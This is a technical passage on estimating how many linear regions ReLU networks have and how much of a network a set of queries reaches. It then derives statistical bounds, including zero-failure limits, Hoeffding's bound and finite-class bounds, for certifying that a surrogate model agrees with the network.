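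The number of regions also depends on the training method. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) compared networks trained on labelled images with self-supervised networks, which learn without labels, typically by learning to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image. They counted the regions in part of a plane through three images. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format as MNIST, an ordinary classifier had 78,178 regions, while a self-supervised network with the same main architecture had 8,080. On MNIST, the counts were 12,817 and 4,297.

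The self-supervised networks were about four percentage points less accurate in both cases, so part of the difference may come from how much the networks had learned. Still, a tenfold difference between networks with the same main architecture shows that an estimate based only on the number of neurons can be far off for a particular network, even when counting only the regions in a plane.

### From slices to the whole input space

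A line and a plane are tiny parts of B's 784-dimensional input space. The next table shows the one-layer formula's results for 192 neurons and different numbers of inputs, alongside the best upper bound from the architecture for three layers of 64 neurons.

| Inputs | Estimate from the one-layer formula | Upper bound from the architecture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 193 | 274,625 |
| 2 | 18,529 | 9.0 × 10⁹ |
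| 5 | 2.1 × 10⁹ | 5.7 × 10²⁰ |
| 10 (network A) | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 6.2 × 10³³ |
| 784 (network B) | 6.3 × 10⁵⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁵⁷ |

The reduction is large for networks with few inputs. Network A probably has around 10¹⁶ regions, while its architecture could produce at least 10²⁸. Network B has more inputs than neurons, so there is no reduction, and the theorem's bound of 2¹⁹² is slightly worse than the architecture bound. "Surprisingly few" therefore fairly describes networks with few inputs and low-dimensional slices through larger ones. Network B has about 18,000 regions in a typical plane but at least 10¹⁹ in total if its first-layer weights are generic.

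The table compares the one-layer formula with average region counts from *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026), to show how good the estimate is for trained networks with more than two inputs. Gaines and Bi trained small networks to separate three clusters of random points and then listed every region in the whole input space.

| Inputs | Hidden layers | Regions counted | One-layer formula |
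|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 layers of 16 | 223,000 | 213,053 |
| 4 | 4 layers of 16 | 624,000 | 679,121 |
| 5 | 3 layers of 16 | 1.78 million | 1.93 million |
| 5 | 4 layers of 16 | 5.03 million | 8.30 million |
| 4 | 4 layers of 4 | 448 | 2,517 |
| 5 | 4 layers of 4 | 1,207 | 6,885 |

With layers of 16 units, the formula is within 10% in three cases and about 65% too high in the fourth. With layers of 4 units, which are no wider than the input, it is more than five times too high. A's layers are more than six times as wide as its input, so 10¹⁶ is a reasonable guess, although nobody can count that many regions to confirm it.

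B is more like the narrow networks. *Estimation and Comparison of Linear Regions for ReLU Networks* (Wang, 2022) compared ways of arranging ten neurons into layers in networks with seven inputs, using 5,000 random networks for each arrangement. A single layer of ten neurons would have 968 linear regions. Layers of 8 and 2 had 648 on average, two layers of 5 had 297, and five layers of 2 had only 8. One reason for the drop is that a narrow layer often outputs only zeros. Training on a standard toy problem (two interleaved spirals) changed these averages too little to close the gaps.

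Depth therefore lowers the count when the layers are narrow compared with the input. B may well have far fewer than 10⁵⁷ activation regions, but given these results, its count could be anywhere from about 10¹⁹ to 10⁵⁷. C needs no estimate because it has only one layer.

These totals all cover the whole input space, and a limited range can contain far fewer regions. The three-input networks of Qi and colleagues had about 12,700 regions in their cube before training, whereas the one-layer formula gives about 147,500 for the entire space. A may likewise have far fewer than 10¹⁶ regions within the range of real loan applications.

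### How the regions fit together

Two regions are neighbours if they share a face, so that moving from one to the other switches exactly one neuron. Gaines and Bi prove that, for generic weights, the regions of a network with n inputs have at most 2n neighbours on average, regardless of the number of layers or their widths. With two inputs, for example, the average is at most four.

Gaines and Bi's proof removes one neuron at a time and tracks the regions and faces that disappear. Each face separates two regions, so the average number of neighbours is twice the number of faces divided by the number of regions. They show by induction that this average never exceeds 2n. They also prove that every region has at least as many neighbours as the smaller of n and the width of the first layer.

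Regions of A therefore have between 10 and 20 neighbours on average. For B, the upper bound of 1,568 is useless because a region cannot have more neighbours than the network has neurons. Each region of B has between 64 and 192 neighbours. In the trained networks with five inputs and four layers of 16 neurons, the average was 9.80, compared with an upper bound of 10.

Gaines and Bi examined an eight-input network for Californian house prices and the final layers of two image classifiers, treating a hidden layer of 5 or 10 neurons as the classifiers' input. In all three, regions containing training data tended to have more neighbours than the 2n limit on the average. Someone who explores outward from real inputs should therefore expect more than 2n neighbours per region.

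Even a network with an enormous number of regions has a modest *diameter*, which is the number of boundaries crossed on the shortest route between the two regions that are furthest apart. For ℓ layers of width at most m, the diameter is at most (m + 1)^ℓ, whatever the number of inputs, because the regions divide any straight line into at most that many pieces. For A and B, this limit is 274,625.

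The measured diameters were much smaller. Networks with 64 neurons in four layers had estimated diameters of about 76 with four inputs and 71 with five, although the five-input networks had eight times as many regions. These diameters are close to the number of neurons, much like Hanin and Rolnick's region counts along lines. Visiting every region can still take a long time, even when the route between any two is short.

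### Counting regions in a particular network

Anyone with the weights can count the regions along a line exactly. The algorithm starts with a line segment and goes through the layers in order. On each piece of the segment, every neuron's weighted sum is an affine function of position, so it crosses zero at most once. The algorithm cuts the piece at each crossing and passes the smaller pieces to the next layer. If a trained network of B's size has about 200 pieces on a line, this takes a fraction of a second.

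A similar method counts the regions on a plane, using polygons instead of line segments. Hanin and Rolnick add one neuron at a time and compute its weighted sum at the corners of each existing polygon. If the signs differ, the neuron's boundary cuts the polygon in two. Unlike a grid of sample points, this method cannot miss small regions. It also works in three or more dimensions, but the number of pieces soon becomes unmanageable.

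Gaines and Bi list every region in the full input space by starting from the region that contains any one input and searching outward. For each region, they test every neuron to see whether its boundary forms one of the region's faces. Each test is a linear program, which maximises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. If the boundary forms a face, switching that neuron on or off gives a neighbouring region, which they add to the queue of regions to search unless they have already listed it.

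For the eight-input housing network, which had 128 neurons, they stopped the search at eight million regions. The one-layer formula gives an estimate of about 1.5 × 10¹² regions for a network of that size, so the search probably found about one region in 190,000. Wang used a different exact method on a computer cluster and could barely finish for MNIST networks with fewer than 20 neurons. *Hyperlyve* (2026) parallelises the enumeration, which helps with small networks. For A, though, enumeration would take about six months even at a billion regions per second, and storing the regions would be another problem.

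Regions can also be counted with integer programming. Serra and colleagues represent each neuron's state as a variable that is either 0 or 1, and use inequalities to tie these variables to the input. A solver then lists every activation pattern, or combination of states, that some input can produce. Stargalla and colleagues point out that this list includes patterns whose inputs fill no volume, so the count can be too high. The method avoids trying all 2ᴴ patterns one by one, but it still has to list the ones that occur.

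When a full count is infeasible, one can bound the number of regions near a given input. *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (Zhu, Lin and Tang, 2020) does this for a ball of radius r centred on the input. Inside the ball, the weighted sum of a first-layer neuron with weight vector w differs from its value at the centre by at most r‖w‖. If the value at the centre is further than that from zero, the neuron cannot switch on or off within the ball. The method propagates similar limits through the later layers and counts the neurons that might switch. If C neurons might switch, the ball intersects at most 2^C regions.

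When C is zero, the ball lies in one region and the network is affine on it. A single query and the weights are enough to prove this for the infinitely many inputs in the ball. The bound becomes looser as the ball grows, because the method assumes that all the worst cases occur at once. Zhu and colleagues tested it on MNIST images of the digits 0 and 4, shrunk to 36 pixels, with a radius of 0.4. During training, boundaries tended to move away from the training images, but the balls around those images still tended to contain more regions than balls around arbitrary points. Both findings rest on upper bounds rather than exact counts.

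### Why no fast general method exists

Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting regions exactly is #P-hard under all six of their definitions, even with one hidden layer. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, and nobody knows a method for either whose running time grows no faster than some power of the input's size. The one-layer formula does not contradict this, because it assumes general position. The hard cases are networks whose boundaries meet in special ways.

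Even deciding whether a network with two or more hidden layers has more than one linear region is NP-hard, so a fast method for this would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are fast to check. The proof starts from a logical formula with n true-or-false variables, where each assignment of values corresponds to a corner of an n-dimensional cube. Stargalla and colleagues construct a network that returns zero everywhere except in small areas around the corners that satisfy the formula. The network is constant and has one linear region if no assignment satisfies the formula, and has more than one region otherwise.

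The result applies to the four definitions of a linear region that depend on the function the network computes, including the one used here. Under the two definitions based on activation patterns, it is trivial to tell whether a network has more than one region, but counting the regions is still hard.

Approximating the count is also hard. For three or more hidden layers and the same four definitions, it is NP-hard to guarantee an estimate that is more than 1/(2ⁿ + 1) of the true count, because the networks in the proof have either one region or at least 2ⁿ + 1, and a better estimate would distinguish the two cases. Activation regions can be counted with little memory by testing all 2ᴴ patterns in turn, but for 192 neurons that would take far too long.

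The construction also shows that a surrogate's fidelity can be hard to check. A surrogate that always answers 0 has perfect global fidelity to one of these networks exactly when the logical formula has no solution. Unless P = NP, no fast method can settle this for every such network, even with full access to the weights. Stargalla and colleagues prove that deciding whether two ReLU networks compute the same function is fast with one hidden layer but coNP-complete with any fixed number of hidden layers from two upwards, which again rules out a fast general method unless P = NP.

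These are worst-case results, and the networks in the proofs are unlike those that ordinary training produces. Stargalla and colleagues suggest that counting may be easier for networks trained by gradient descent (the standard method of adjusting the weights in small steps), since these seem to have fewer regions. However, the weights of a network from an untrusted source may not have come from ordinary training.

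## Working out what share of a network the queries reach

The share of a network that N queries reach depends on how we measure it. We can count the regions they visit, add up the probability of those regions, or work out how much of the input space lies near a query. These measures can give very different results. Suppose a network has a billion regions and 99% of the inputs from the query distribution fall in one of them. Ten queries from that distribution visit at most a hundred-millionth of the regions, but at least one query almost certainly lands in the region with 99% of the inputs, in which case the unseen mass is at most 1%.

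### Region coverage

Each query falls in one region, so N queries reach at most N of a network's R regions, and region coverage is at most N/R. The table gives this limit for the region counts from the previous two sections. In the last column, 10²⁶ operations are enough for 6 × 10²¹ queries to A, 8 × 10²⁰ to B or 10¹⁹ to C.

| Network and region count | 10⁴ queries | 10⁶ queries | 10⁹ queries | 10²⁶ operations |
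|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first-layer minimum (1.8 × 10¹¹) | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.005 | no limit |
| A, estimate (1.6 × 10¹⁶) | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | no limit |
| B, first-layer minimum (1.8 × 10¹⁹) | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | no limit |
| B, upper bound (1.8 × 10⁵⁷) | 6 × 10⁻⁵⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁵² | 6 × 10⁻⁴⁹ | 4 × 10⁻³⁷ |
| C, exact for generic weights (4 × 10⁷⁴⁸) | 2 × 10⁻⁷⁴⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁷⁴³ | 2 × 10⁻⁷⁴⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁷³⁰ |

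The rows for the first-layer minimum give an upper bound on the share of activation regions that the queries can reach, for any network of that shape with generic first-layer weights. A billion queries to B visit at most one activation region in 18 billion, and a smaller share if the later layers add regions.

"No limit" means that there are more queries than regions, so N/R no longer limits the share of regions the queries could reach. Random queries may still miss some regions, because they often land in large regions that earlier queries have already reached, and some regions are so small that even 10²¹ queries would probably miss them.

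All these counts cover the whole input space, so a billion queries could reach a larger share of the regions that valid MNIST images occupy. Region coverage also weights all regions equally, even if one contains a tenth of all digits and another contains none. Measuring unseen mass instead avoids both problems.

### Estimating the unseen mass

The *Good–Turing estimate* of the unseen mass is the number of regions that contain exactly one query, divided by N. It can be calculated without knowing how many regions there are. The method comes from Alan Turing's codebreaking team in the Second World War, and his co-worker I. J. Good later analysed it.

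The estimate works because any query can be treated as the last one sent, in which case it reached a new region if no other query fell there. Averaging over all the queries gives the fraction that are alone in their regions, which is a fair measure of how often one more query would land in a new region.

Maurer (2022) proves in *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* that the estimate from N queries is, on average, too high by between 0 and 1/N. Its typical (root-mean-square) error is at most √(7/N), which is about 0.026 for ten thousand queries and 0.0026 for a million. The queries must be independent draws from the query distribution, and the network must not depend on them, so its own training data do not strictly qualify. The tester also needs the network's weights, because the outputs alone don't show which region a query fell in.

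The redundancy ratio alone puts limits on the estimate. Suppose n queries fall in m regions, and s of these regions contain one query each. The other m − s regions contain at least two each, so

n ≥ s + 2(m − s), which gives s ≥ 2m − n.

Dividing by n gives s/n ≥ 1 − 2r, where r = (n − m)/n is the redundancy ratio. Since s is at most m, the estimate s/n is also at most 1 − r. If 10,000 queries fall in 9,000 regions, for example, r is 0.1 and the estimated unseen mass is between 80% and 90%. If r is above one half, the lower limit is negative and therefore useless, but the upper limit is still useful.

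A tester can put an upper limit on the unseen mass itself by counting how many of the last m queries entered a region that no earlier query had visited. If none of the last 100,000 did, one of Maurer's inequalities implies that the unseen mass is below 0.009% with 95% confidence.

A different sample of the same size would have left a similar unseen mass. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) restates a bound showing that the chance of the unseen mass exceeding its average by more than ε is at most e^(−ε²N). For a million queries and an ε of 0.003, the chance is at most about one in 8,000.

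These errors are small in absolute terms, but they can be large relative to a tiny unseen mass. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) points out that no method can guarantee a small relative error without assumptions about the distribution. In the small network with the fourth neuron, if a million queries all miss the triangle in the corner, the Good–Turing estimate is zero. The true unseen mass is 5 in ten million, and the surrogate is wrong by a factor of eleven in the triangle.

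### Redundancy ratios in trained networks

He, Lei and colleagues introduced the redundancy ratio and reported the main measurements in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (2021). They trained networks of many designs on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. In nearly every case the ratio was close to zero, so almost every image had an activation region to itself. By the formula above, the estimated unseen mass is close to 1, so the next image will almost certainly fall in a region that contains no earlier image.

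The exceptions were very narrow networks. With a single hidden layer of three neurons, the ratio on MNIST was nearly 1, because thousands of images had to share at most eight patterns. It fell to almost zero as He and colleagues widened the layer towards 100 neurons. Even networks with five layers of ten neurons had ratios of only about 0.1 on the CIFAR-10 training images and 0.04 on the test images.

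Even an untrained network gave almost every MNIST image its own region, because random boundaries cut the space finely enough. In networks with five layers of 40 neurons, the first layer's pattern alone separated nearly all the CIFAR-10 images. The patterns of later layers, taken one at a time, were more redundant.

A redundancy ratio near zero on 10,000 images does not predict how much of the network a million would reach. If there were 500,000 equally likely regions, 10,000 queries would have a redundancy ratio of only 0.01, but a million queries would reduce the unseen mass to about 14%. The Good–Turing estimate applies to the number of queries actually made, so a tester with a larger budget should compute it again.

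*Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) gives region counts for smaller problems, including one based on credit records from the scoring company FICO. The first three networks below had four hidden layers of 40 neurons, and the house-price network had two layers of 20. The ratios and the limits in the last column follow from the published counts. The limits are only a rough guide, because the counts are for training cases.

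| Data | Inputs | Training cases | Regions visited | Redundancy ratio | Limits on the Good–Turing estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial wave | 1 | 1,600 | 64 | 0.96 | 0 to 0.04 |
| Two artificial circles | 2 | 1,600 | 530 | 0.67 | 0 to 0.33 |
| Credit records | 35 | 7,896 | 7,423 | 0.06 | 0.88 to 0.94 |
| Boston house prices | 13 | 404 | 155 | 0.62 | 0 to 0.38 |

A lender with a network like A could therefore have either a high or a low unseen mass. It could find out which in seconds by computing the activation patterns of a few thousand applications.

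Other work on image classifiers agrees with He and colleagues. *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks* (Ji, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the great majority of test inputs to deep networks produce patterns that no training input produced.

*ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) describes a method for predicting a network's most probable patterns and tests it on a network with three layers of 16 neurons trained on MNIST. For a given digit, the method fixes the neurons that are in one state more than a set percentage of the time, and lets up to ten others per layer vary. With a threshold of 90%, the predicted sets included the patterns of 63% to 100% of test images, depending on the digit. With a threshold of 60%, they included only 1% to 16%. Most of the probability can therefore lie in a small part of the 2⁴⁸ conceivable patterns. But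 ten free neurons in each of three layers still allow about a billion patterns, which may be too many for most query budgets.

The unseen mass also depends on how the network was trained. Wei, Qi and Shen (2026), in *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization*, added a penalty early in training that pulls each neuron's weighted sum towards zero on the training data. This moves the neuron's boundary closer to the data, because the distance from an input to the boundary is the size of the weighted sum divided by its slope. The penalty produced more regions on toy problems, and accuracy on the ImageNet photograph collection was about the same or slightly better. Two networks with the same architecture and similar accuracy can therefore divide the space around the data quite differently.

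### Why random inputs shared regions

He et al. also tested networks on random inputs and got the opposite result. The networks had one hidden layer of 40, 50 or 60 neurons and were trained on MNIST, and the inputs were drawn uniformly from the ball of radius 1 around the origin. The redundancy ratio was above 0.8, so the estimated unseen mass was below 0.2.

They suggest that training shrinks the regions near the data and leaves distant regions mostly unchanged. As evidence, they measured how far regions extend in random directions and found shorter distances around real images than around random points.

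However, the random points were much closer to the origin than the images. The paper by He and colleagues describes the two scales as comparable because all pixel values had been scaled to between 0 and 1. But a random point in the unit ball of 784-dimensional space is almost exactly 1 from the origin, while a typical MNIST image is about 9 from it. Two random points are about 1.4 apart, compared with about 10 for two images, so the random points would share regions more often even if all regions were the same size.

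For a neuron whose weight vector has length ‖w‖, the weighted sum over the random points (leaving out the bias) has a standard deviation of about ‖w‖/28, since 28 is the square root of 784. A bias larger than 0.11‖w‖ in either direction is more than three standard deviations, so it keeps the neuron in one state for at least 99.8% of the random points. Real images are nine times further from the origin and can switch the same neuron much more easily. If only eleven neurons switched freely and the rest stayed fixed, there would be 2,048 patterns, and 10,000 random points would have a redundancy ratio of about 0.8.

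This explanation depends on the biases. In a one-layer network with no biases, multiplying an input by a positive number never switches a neuron on or off, so the scale of the inputs could not matter. He and colleagues do not report the biases. They also do not report a test with random points at a distance of 9, which would be the obvious way to check the explanation.

Hanin and Rolnick come closest to such a test. They found that random points matched to MNIST's pixel values were about as far from the nearest region boundary as real digits were. This suggests that scale and position matter more than anything special about digits, although distance to a boundary is not the same as redundancy. Until someone repeats the experiment behind the 80% figure at matching scales, that figure is best read as a result about points near the origin.

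Earlier work is also in some tension with the hypothesis of He and colleagues. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) cites a study in which networks that generalised better had larger regions around data points, while networks trained on random labels had many small ones. Regions could be larger in this sense and still contain only one image each, because the images are so far apart.

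### Distances in 784 dimensions

The third way to measure reach is by distance, since inputs close to a query are likely to get a similar answer. A few hundred queries can be spread over a two-dimensional square so that every point is close to one of them, but this is impossible in 784 dimensions.

Shrinking the radius of a 784-dimensional ball by 1% reduces its volume to 0.99⁷⁸⁴ of what it was, or about 0.04%. About 99.96% of uniformly drawn points therefore lie in the outer 1% of the radius. Two random directions are also nearly at right angles, usually within 4° of 90°. In a ball of radius 1, only about one pair of random points in 100,000 is less than 1.3 apart.

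Covering the unit ball with balls of half its radius takes at least 2⁷⁸⁴ of them, or about 10²³⁶, because each has 1/2⁷⁸⁴ of the volume. With the largest budget for B, at most 10⁻²¹⁵ of the unit ball therefore lies within half a radius of a query. For A, which has ten inputs, the same argument gives a minimum of only 1,024 balls.

These are instances of *concentration of measure*. On a high-dimensional sphere, any function that changes slowly has almost the same value at almost every point. This can make a useless surrogate look good. For example, a network with 784 inputs can return the first one, x₁, using only two neurons, since x₁ = max(0, x₁) − max(0, −x₁). Its output ranges from −1 to 1 on the unit sphere, but at random points it has a standard deviation of 1/28 and is more than 0.2 from zero only about twice in 100 million draws. A surrogate that always outputs 0 would have about a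 98% chance of agreeing with the network to within 0.2 on all of a million random queries.

Those queries would visit both of the network's activation regions, so region coverage would be complete and the unseen mass would be zero. The surrogate would still be off by 1 where x₁ is 1 and all other inputs are 0. Visiting a region is not enough to check it if all the queries there fall where the output hardly varies.

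For similar reasons, uniform queries miss natural inputs. A typical MNIST digit has about 630 black pixels out of 784. If we choose every pixel uniformly between 0 and 1, only about 78 are darker than 0.1. The probability that at least 600 are is below 10⁻⁴²⁰, so even 10²¹ uniform queries would not produce an image with a background as dark as a digit's. A uniform image is also at a Euclidean distance of about 16 from a typical digit, which is farther than the digits are from one another. If a surrogate agrees with the network on uniform noise, that is therefore little evidence that it agrees on digits.

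### How far agreement at one query extends

Suppose the network's output changes by at most L₁ per unit of distance, and the surrogate's by at most L₂. Mathematicians call such limits *Lipschitz constants*. If the two models differ by δ at a query, then at distance d from it they differ by at most

δ + (L₁ + L₂) × d.

The two models therefore agree to within a tolerance ε at every input within a distance of (ε − δ)/(L₁ + L₂) from the query. If they agree exactly at the query, the tolerance is 0.1 and both constants are 1, this distance is 0.05. It is shorter for steeper models or a stricter tolerance.

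A decision tree has no Lipschitz constant, because its output jumps at every split. The argument still works inside a single leaf, where the tree is constant and L₂ is zero, but not beyond it.

To prove global fidelity this way, the tester needs a query within 0.05 of every input in the domain. By the same volume comparison as before, covering the cube where all inputs lie between 0 and 1 takes at least 4 × 10¹² queries for A and at least 10¹⁶⁷³ for B. For A, a grid with 32 values per input is fine enough and takes about 10¹⁵ queries. This is too many for the three ordinary budgets but well within the 10²⁶-operation budget, so brute force can prove global fidelity when a network has few inputs and known, gentle slopes.

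One can also measure coverage over the query distribution instead of the cube. Maurer extends the Good–Turing rule to distances. The share of queries with no other query within distance d estimates the probability that a new input is further than d from all of them, again with a typical error of at most √(7/N). This version doesn't need the weights. For MNIST and a distance of 0.05, nearly every image would have no other image within that distance, so the guarantee would cover almost none of the distribution.

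Maurer notes that real data usually vary in far fewer independent ways than they have dimensions. But even if digits varied in only 15 independent ways, placing a query within 0.05 of every digit, rather than within 10, would multiply the number of queries by 200¹⁵, or about 3 × 10³⁴.

His paper also shows how much the choice of queries can matter. If inputs come from the surface of a high-dimensional unit sphere, almost every new input is more than 1.3 from all of a modest number of random queries. A single query at the centre is 1 from every input, so it can cover more inputs than thousands of random queries if agreement extends that far, though no choice of queries helps if agreement extends only 0.05.

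### Grids, even spacing and adaptive queries

Placing the queries on a grid avoids near-duplicates but doesn't remove these limits, because the size of the grid grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For A, 10⁴ queries allow two values per input, 10⁶ allow three and 10⁹ allow seven. The 10²⁶-operation budget allows about 150. For B, none of these budgets allows even two.

Low-discrepancy sequences, such as Sobol and Halton sequences, spread points more evenly than random draws and can be stopped after any number of points. They are useful for estimating averages when there are few inputs, or when the function depends mainly on a few of them. The usual bound on their error is proportional to (log N)ⁿ/N for N queries and n inputs. With ten inputs and a billion queries, this expression is in the thousands, so the bound guarantees nothing, although the method may still do well in practice.

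Cutting every input's range in half divides B's cube into 2⁷⁸⁴ smaller cubes. Even if 10²¹ points all fall in different cubes, they reach only a fraction of about 10⁻²¹⁵ of the cubes.

Adaptive sampling uses earlier answers to choose the next query, for instance by searching near inputs where the surrogate was almost wrong. It can find disagreements much faster than random sampling if the earlier answers help locate them, but it can't improve the worst case. A second network could give the same answers at every query and still have a narrow spike between two of the queried inputs, like the fourth neuron's triangle. An adaptive method that makes no random choices gets the same answers from both networks, so it makes the same queries and never finds the spike. Random choices help only if one of them hits the spike. Limiting the slope limits the spike's height, which is why the Lipschitz argument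 needs a constant that the tester knows in advance.

### Counting prompts

Language models receive text rather than numbers, so we can count their possible inputs directly. The text is split into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. OPT-125M has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are about 50,000²⁰, or 10⁹⁴, possible prompts of 20 tokens.

The model takes roughly 5 × 10⁹ operations to process a 20-token prompt, so 10²⁶ operations are enough for about 2 × 10¹⁶ prompts, or 2 × 10⁻⁷⁸ of the 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of that length. Nearly all of those are gibberish. But if only 20 continuations were plausible at each position, there would be 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶, plausible prompts, and the queries could cover only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of them.

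Very short prompts are an exception. There are only about 10¹⁴ three-token prompts, so the 10²⁶-operation budget would cover all of them. Checking them all would prove global fidelity on three-token prompts without any assumption about slopes or regions.

### Unvisited regions may behave like visited ones

None of these shares shows that a surrogate is wrong. The network's output doesn't jump at a region boundary, and all the regions share the same weights. An unvisited region may therefore have almost the same affine function as a visited neighbor, and a surrogate that matches the network in one may well match it in the other.

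The credit records are a good example. Nearly every applicant had a separate activation region, so a new applicant would probably fall in an unvisited one. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* describes a procedure that merges regions with similar affine functions and fits one simple model to each group. For the credit data it needed 1.55 groups on average over 100 repetitions, and usually a single logistic regression, a standard linear method, was enough. The merged model's score on test data was 0.805, compared with 0.800 for the network. (The score is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.)

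This comparison measures accuracy rather than fidelity, because the procedure fits the merged model to the real outcomes. The network's own affine functions provide more direct evidence. The paper takes the functions from the ten regions with the most training cases and applies each one to the whole training set. Nine of the ten still predicted well, so a function from one region also worked fairly well across thousands of others. Merging worked less well for the two artificial circles, where it lowered the score from 0.917 to 0.872.

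Image classifiers show a similar regularity. A new pattern of active neurons usually resembles the patterns of training images in the same class, even if that exact pattern has not occurred before. In *The Sign Code*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept only the record of which neurons in a network's last hidden layer were positive. They then classified each test image by a majority vote among the training images with the most similar patterns. Across 540 models, this did about as well as the full network when the network was wide and deep.

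The resemblance has to be close, however. When Göring and colleagues switched a random 20% of the signs in every layer, accuracy fell to about 10%, chance level for ten classes. Ji and colleagues found that networks made more mistakes on inputs whose patterns were far from those of most training inputs. Discarding such inputs raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. If surrogates behave the same way, a tester should worry less about how many regions remain unvisited than about how much their patterns differ from those of the visited regions.

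Low region coverage therefore shows that the queries have not sampled all of a network's behaviour, but it is not evidence of low fidelity. The surrogate for the credit data could be excellent even though 88% of the probability lies in regions the queries did not reach. Conversely, the surrogate that always returned 0 was poor, although the queries had reached every region.

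## Certifying average agreement from a random sample

The number of regions does not matter for a claim about average agreement. Once we fix the network, the surrogate, a tolerance and a query distribution, the disagreement rate is a fixed number p, and each fresh query independently finds a disagreement with probability p. The distribution of the number of disagreements in N queries therefore depends only on N and p, whether an input consists of two numbers or 784, and whether the disagreements lie in one region or in 10¹⁹. For the same reason, an opinion poll of a thousand randomly chosen people describes a large country about as well as a small one.

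Someone who only wants to know how often a surrogate will be wrong in ordinary use can therefore ignore region counts. About 18,400 random queries are enough to measure the disagreement rate to within one percentage point, although they fall in at most about two in a trillion of network A's estimated 10¹⁶ regions. Langford (2005) proves the standard results in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* and notes that their only unverifiable assumption is that the inputs are drawn independently from the distribution in question. His theorems concern a classifier's errors on labelled examples, but they also apply here if the network's output replaces the correct label.

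### A test with no disagreements

If the disagreement rate is p, the chance that N fresh queries all agree is (1 − p)ᴺ. This is at most e^(−pN), so it falls below 5% once p exceeds ln(20)/N, or about 3/N. If all N queries agree, 3/N is therefore a 95% upper limit on the disagreement rate. For a general confidence level 1 − δ, the limit is ln(1/δ)/N.

Suppose a surrogate of B names the same digit as B on all 10,000 images in MNIST's test set, and neither model has used those images before. The upper confidence limit on their disagreement rate is then 0.03%. If they agreed on all of a million fresh images, the limit would be 3 in a million, and for a billion it would be 3 in a billion.

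B can process a billion images in seconds, so the supply of images limits the sample size. Drawing a million times from the same 10,000 images only estimates agreement on those images, which a single pass through them measures exactly. But the images don't need labels, so they are much easier to collect than ordinary test data.

The 95% means that if a surrogate's disagreement rate is above 3/N, at most 5% of tests of it will be clean. It doesn't mean that 95% of the surrogates with clean tests are good. Someone who tests hundreds of bad surrogates will eventually get a clean test, and all such results will be misleading.

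### A test with some disagreements

If k of the N queries disagree, the exact upper limit is the largest p for which k or fewer disagreements would still have a 5% chance. A computer finds it from the binomial distribution. When k is small compared with N, the limits are close to the following numbers divided by N:

| Disagreements found | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% upper limit, multiplied by N | 3.0 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 10.5 | 17.0 | 118 |

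One disagreement in a million queries raises the limit from 3 to 4.7 in a million. It also disproves any claim that the surrogate matches the network everywhere.

*Hoeffding's bound* is less precise but simpler, and it shows in advance how many queries a given accuracy requires. It limits the chance that the observed rate k/N is too low by γ or more:

1. For any λ > 0, k is at most N(p − γ) exactly when e^(−λk) is at least e^(−λN(p − γ)). A positive quantity reaches a threshold with probability at most its mean divided by the threshold, so the chance is at most e^(λN(p − γ)) times the mean of e^(−λk).
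2. Because the draws are independent, that mean equals (1 − p + pe^(−λ))ᴺ.
3. Choosing the best λ turns the limit into e^(−N·KL), where KL = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) and q = p − γ.
4. KL is never less than 2γ², so the chance is at most e^(−2Nγ²).

The same argument works for rates that are too high. The chance of an error of γ or more in either direction is therefore at most 2e^(−2Nγ²), and keeping it below δ takes

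N = ln(2/δ) / (2γ²)

queries. For one percentage point at 95% confidence, that is ln(40)/0.0002, or about 18,400. Halving the margin takes four times as many queries.

If a surrogate of B disagrees on 922 of 18,445 images, the observed rate is 5.0% and Hoeffding's bound puts the true rate between 4% and 6%. The exact method narrows the range to about 4.7% to 5.3%. The two methods differ by a much larger factor when the observed rate is near zero. After a million images with no disagreements, the one-sided version of Hoeffding's bound gives an upper limit of 0.12%, 400 times the exact one.

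Langford warns against a third method, which takes the observed disagreement rate plus or minus two standard errors. If the sample contains no disagreements, the estimated standard error is zero, so this method gives a disagreement rate of exactly zero, however few queries were made.

### What it costs to reuse the fitting queries

These limits assume that the surrogate was final before anyone drew the test queries. Queries used to fit the surrogate can't also test it, because a lookup table could store the network's answers to those queries and return 0 for any other input. It would agree perfectly on the stored queries and might be wrong everywhere else.

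Ordinary fitting has the same problem in a milder form. Suppose an analyst tries 1,000 rule lists on the same 3,000 queries, and each one disagrees with the network on 0.2% of all inputs. A single rule list has only a 0.25% chance of matching the network on every query. But if the rule lists go wrong on unrelated inputs, there is a 91% chance that at least one of them matches on every query. By the 3/N rule, the analyst would then report a disagreement rate below 0.1%, half the true rate.

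The analyst can still use those queries by paying for the search. Let G be the set of all surrogates that the fitting procedure could have returned, and |G| their number. A surrogate with a disagreement rate above ε survives N queries with probability at most e^(−εN), so the chance that any such surrogate in G survives is at most |G|e^(−εN). Setting this equal to δ gives

ε = (ln|G| + ln(1/δ)) / N.

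This *finite-class bound* holds for whichever member of G the analyst picks, provided that G was fixed before the queries.

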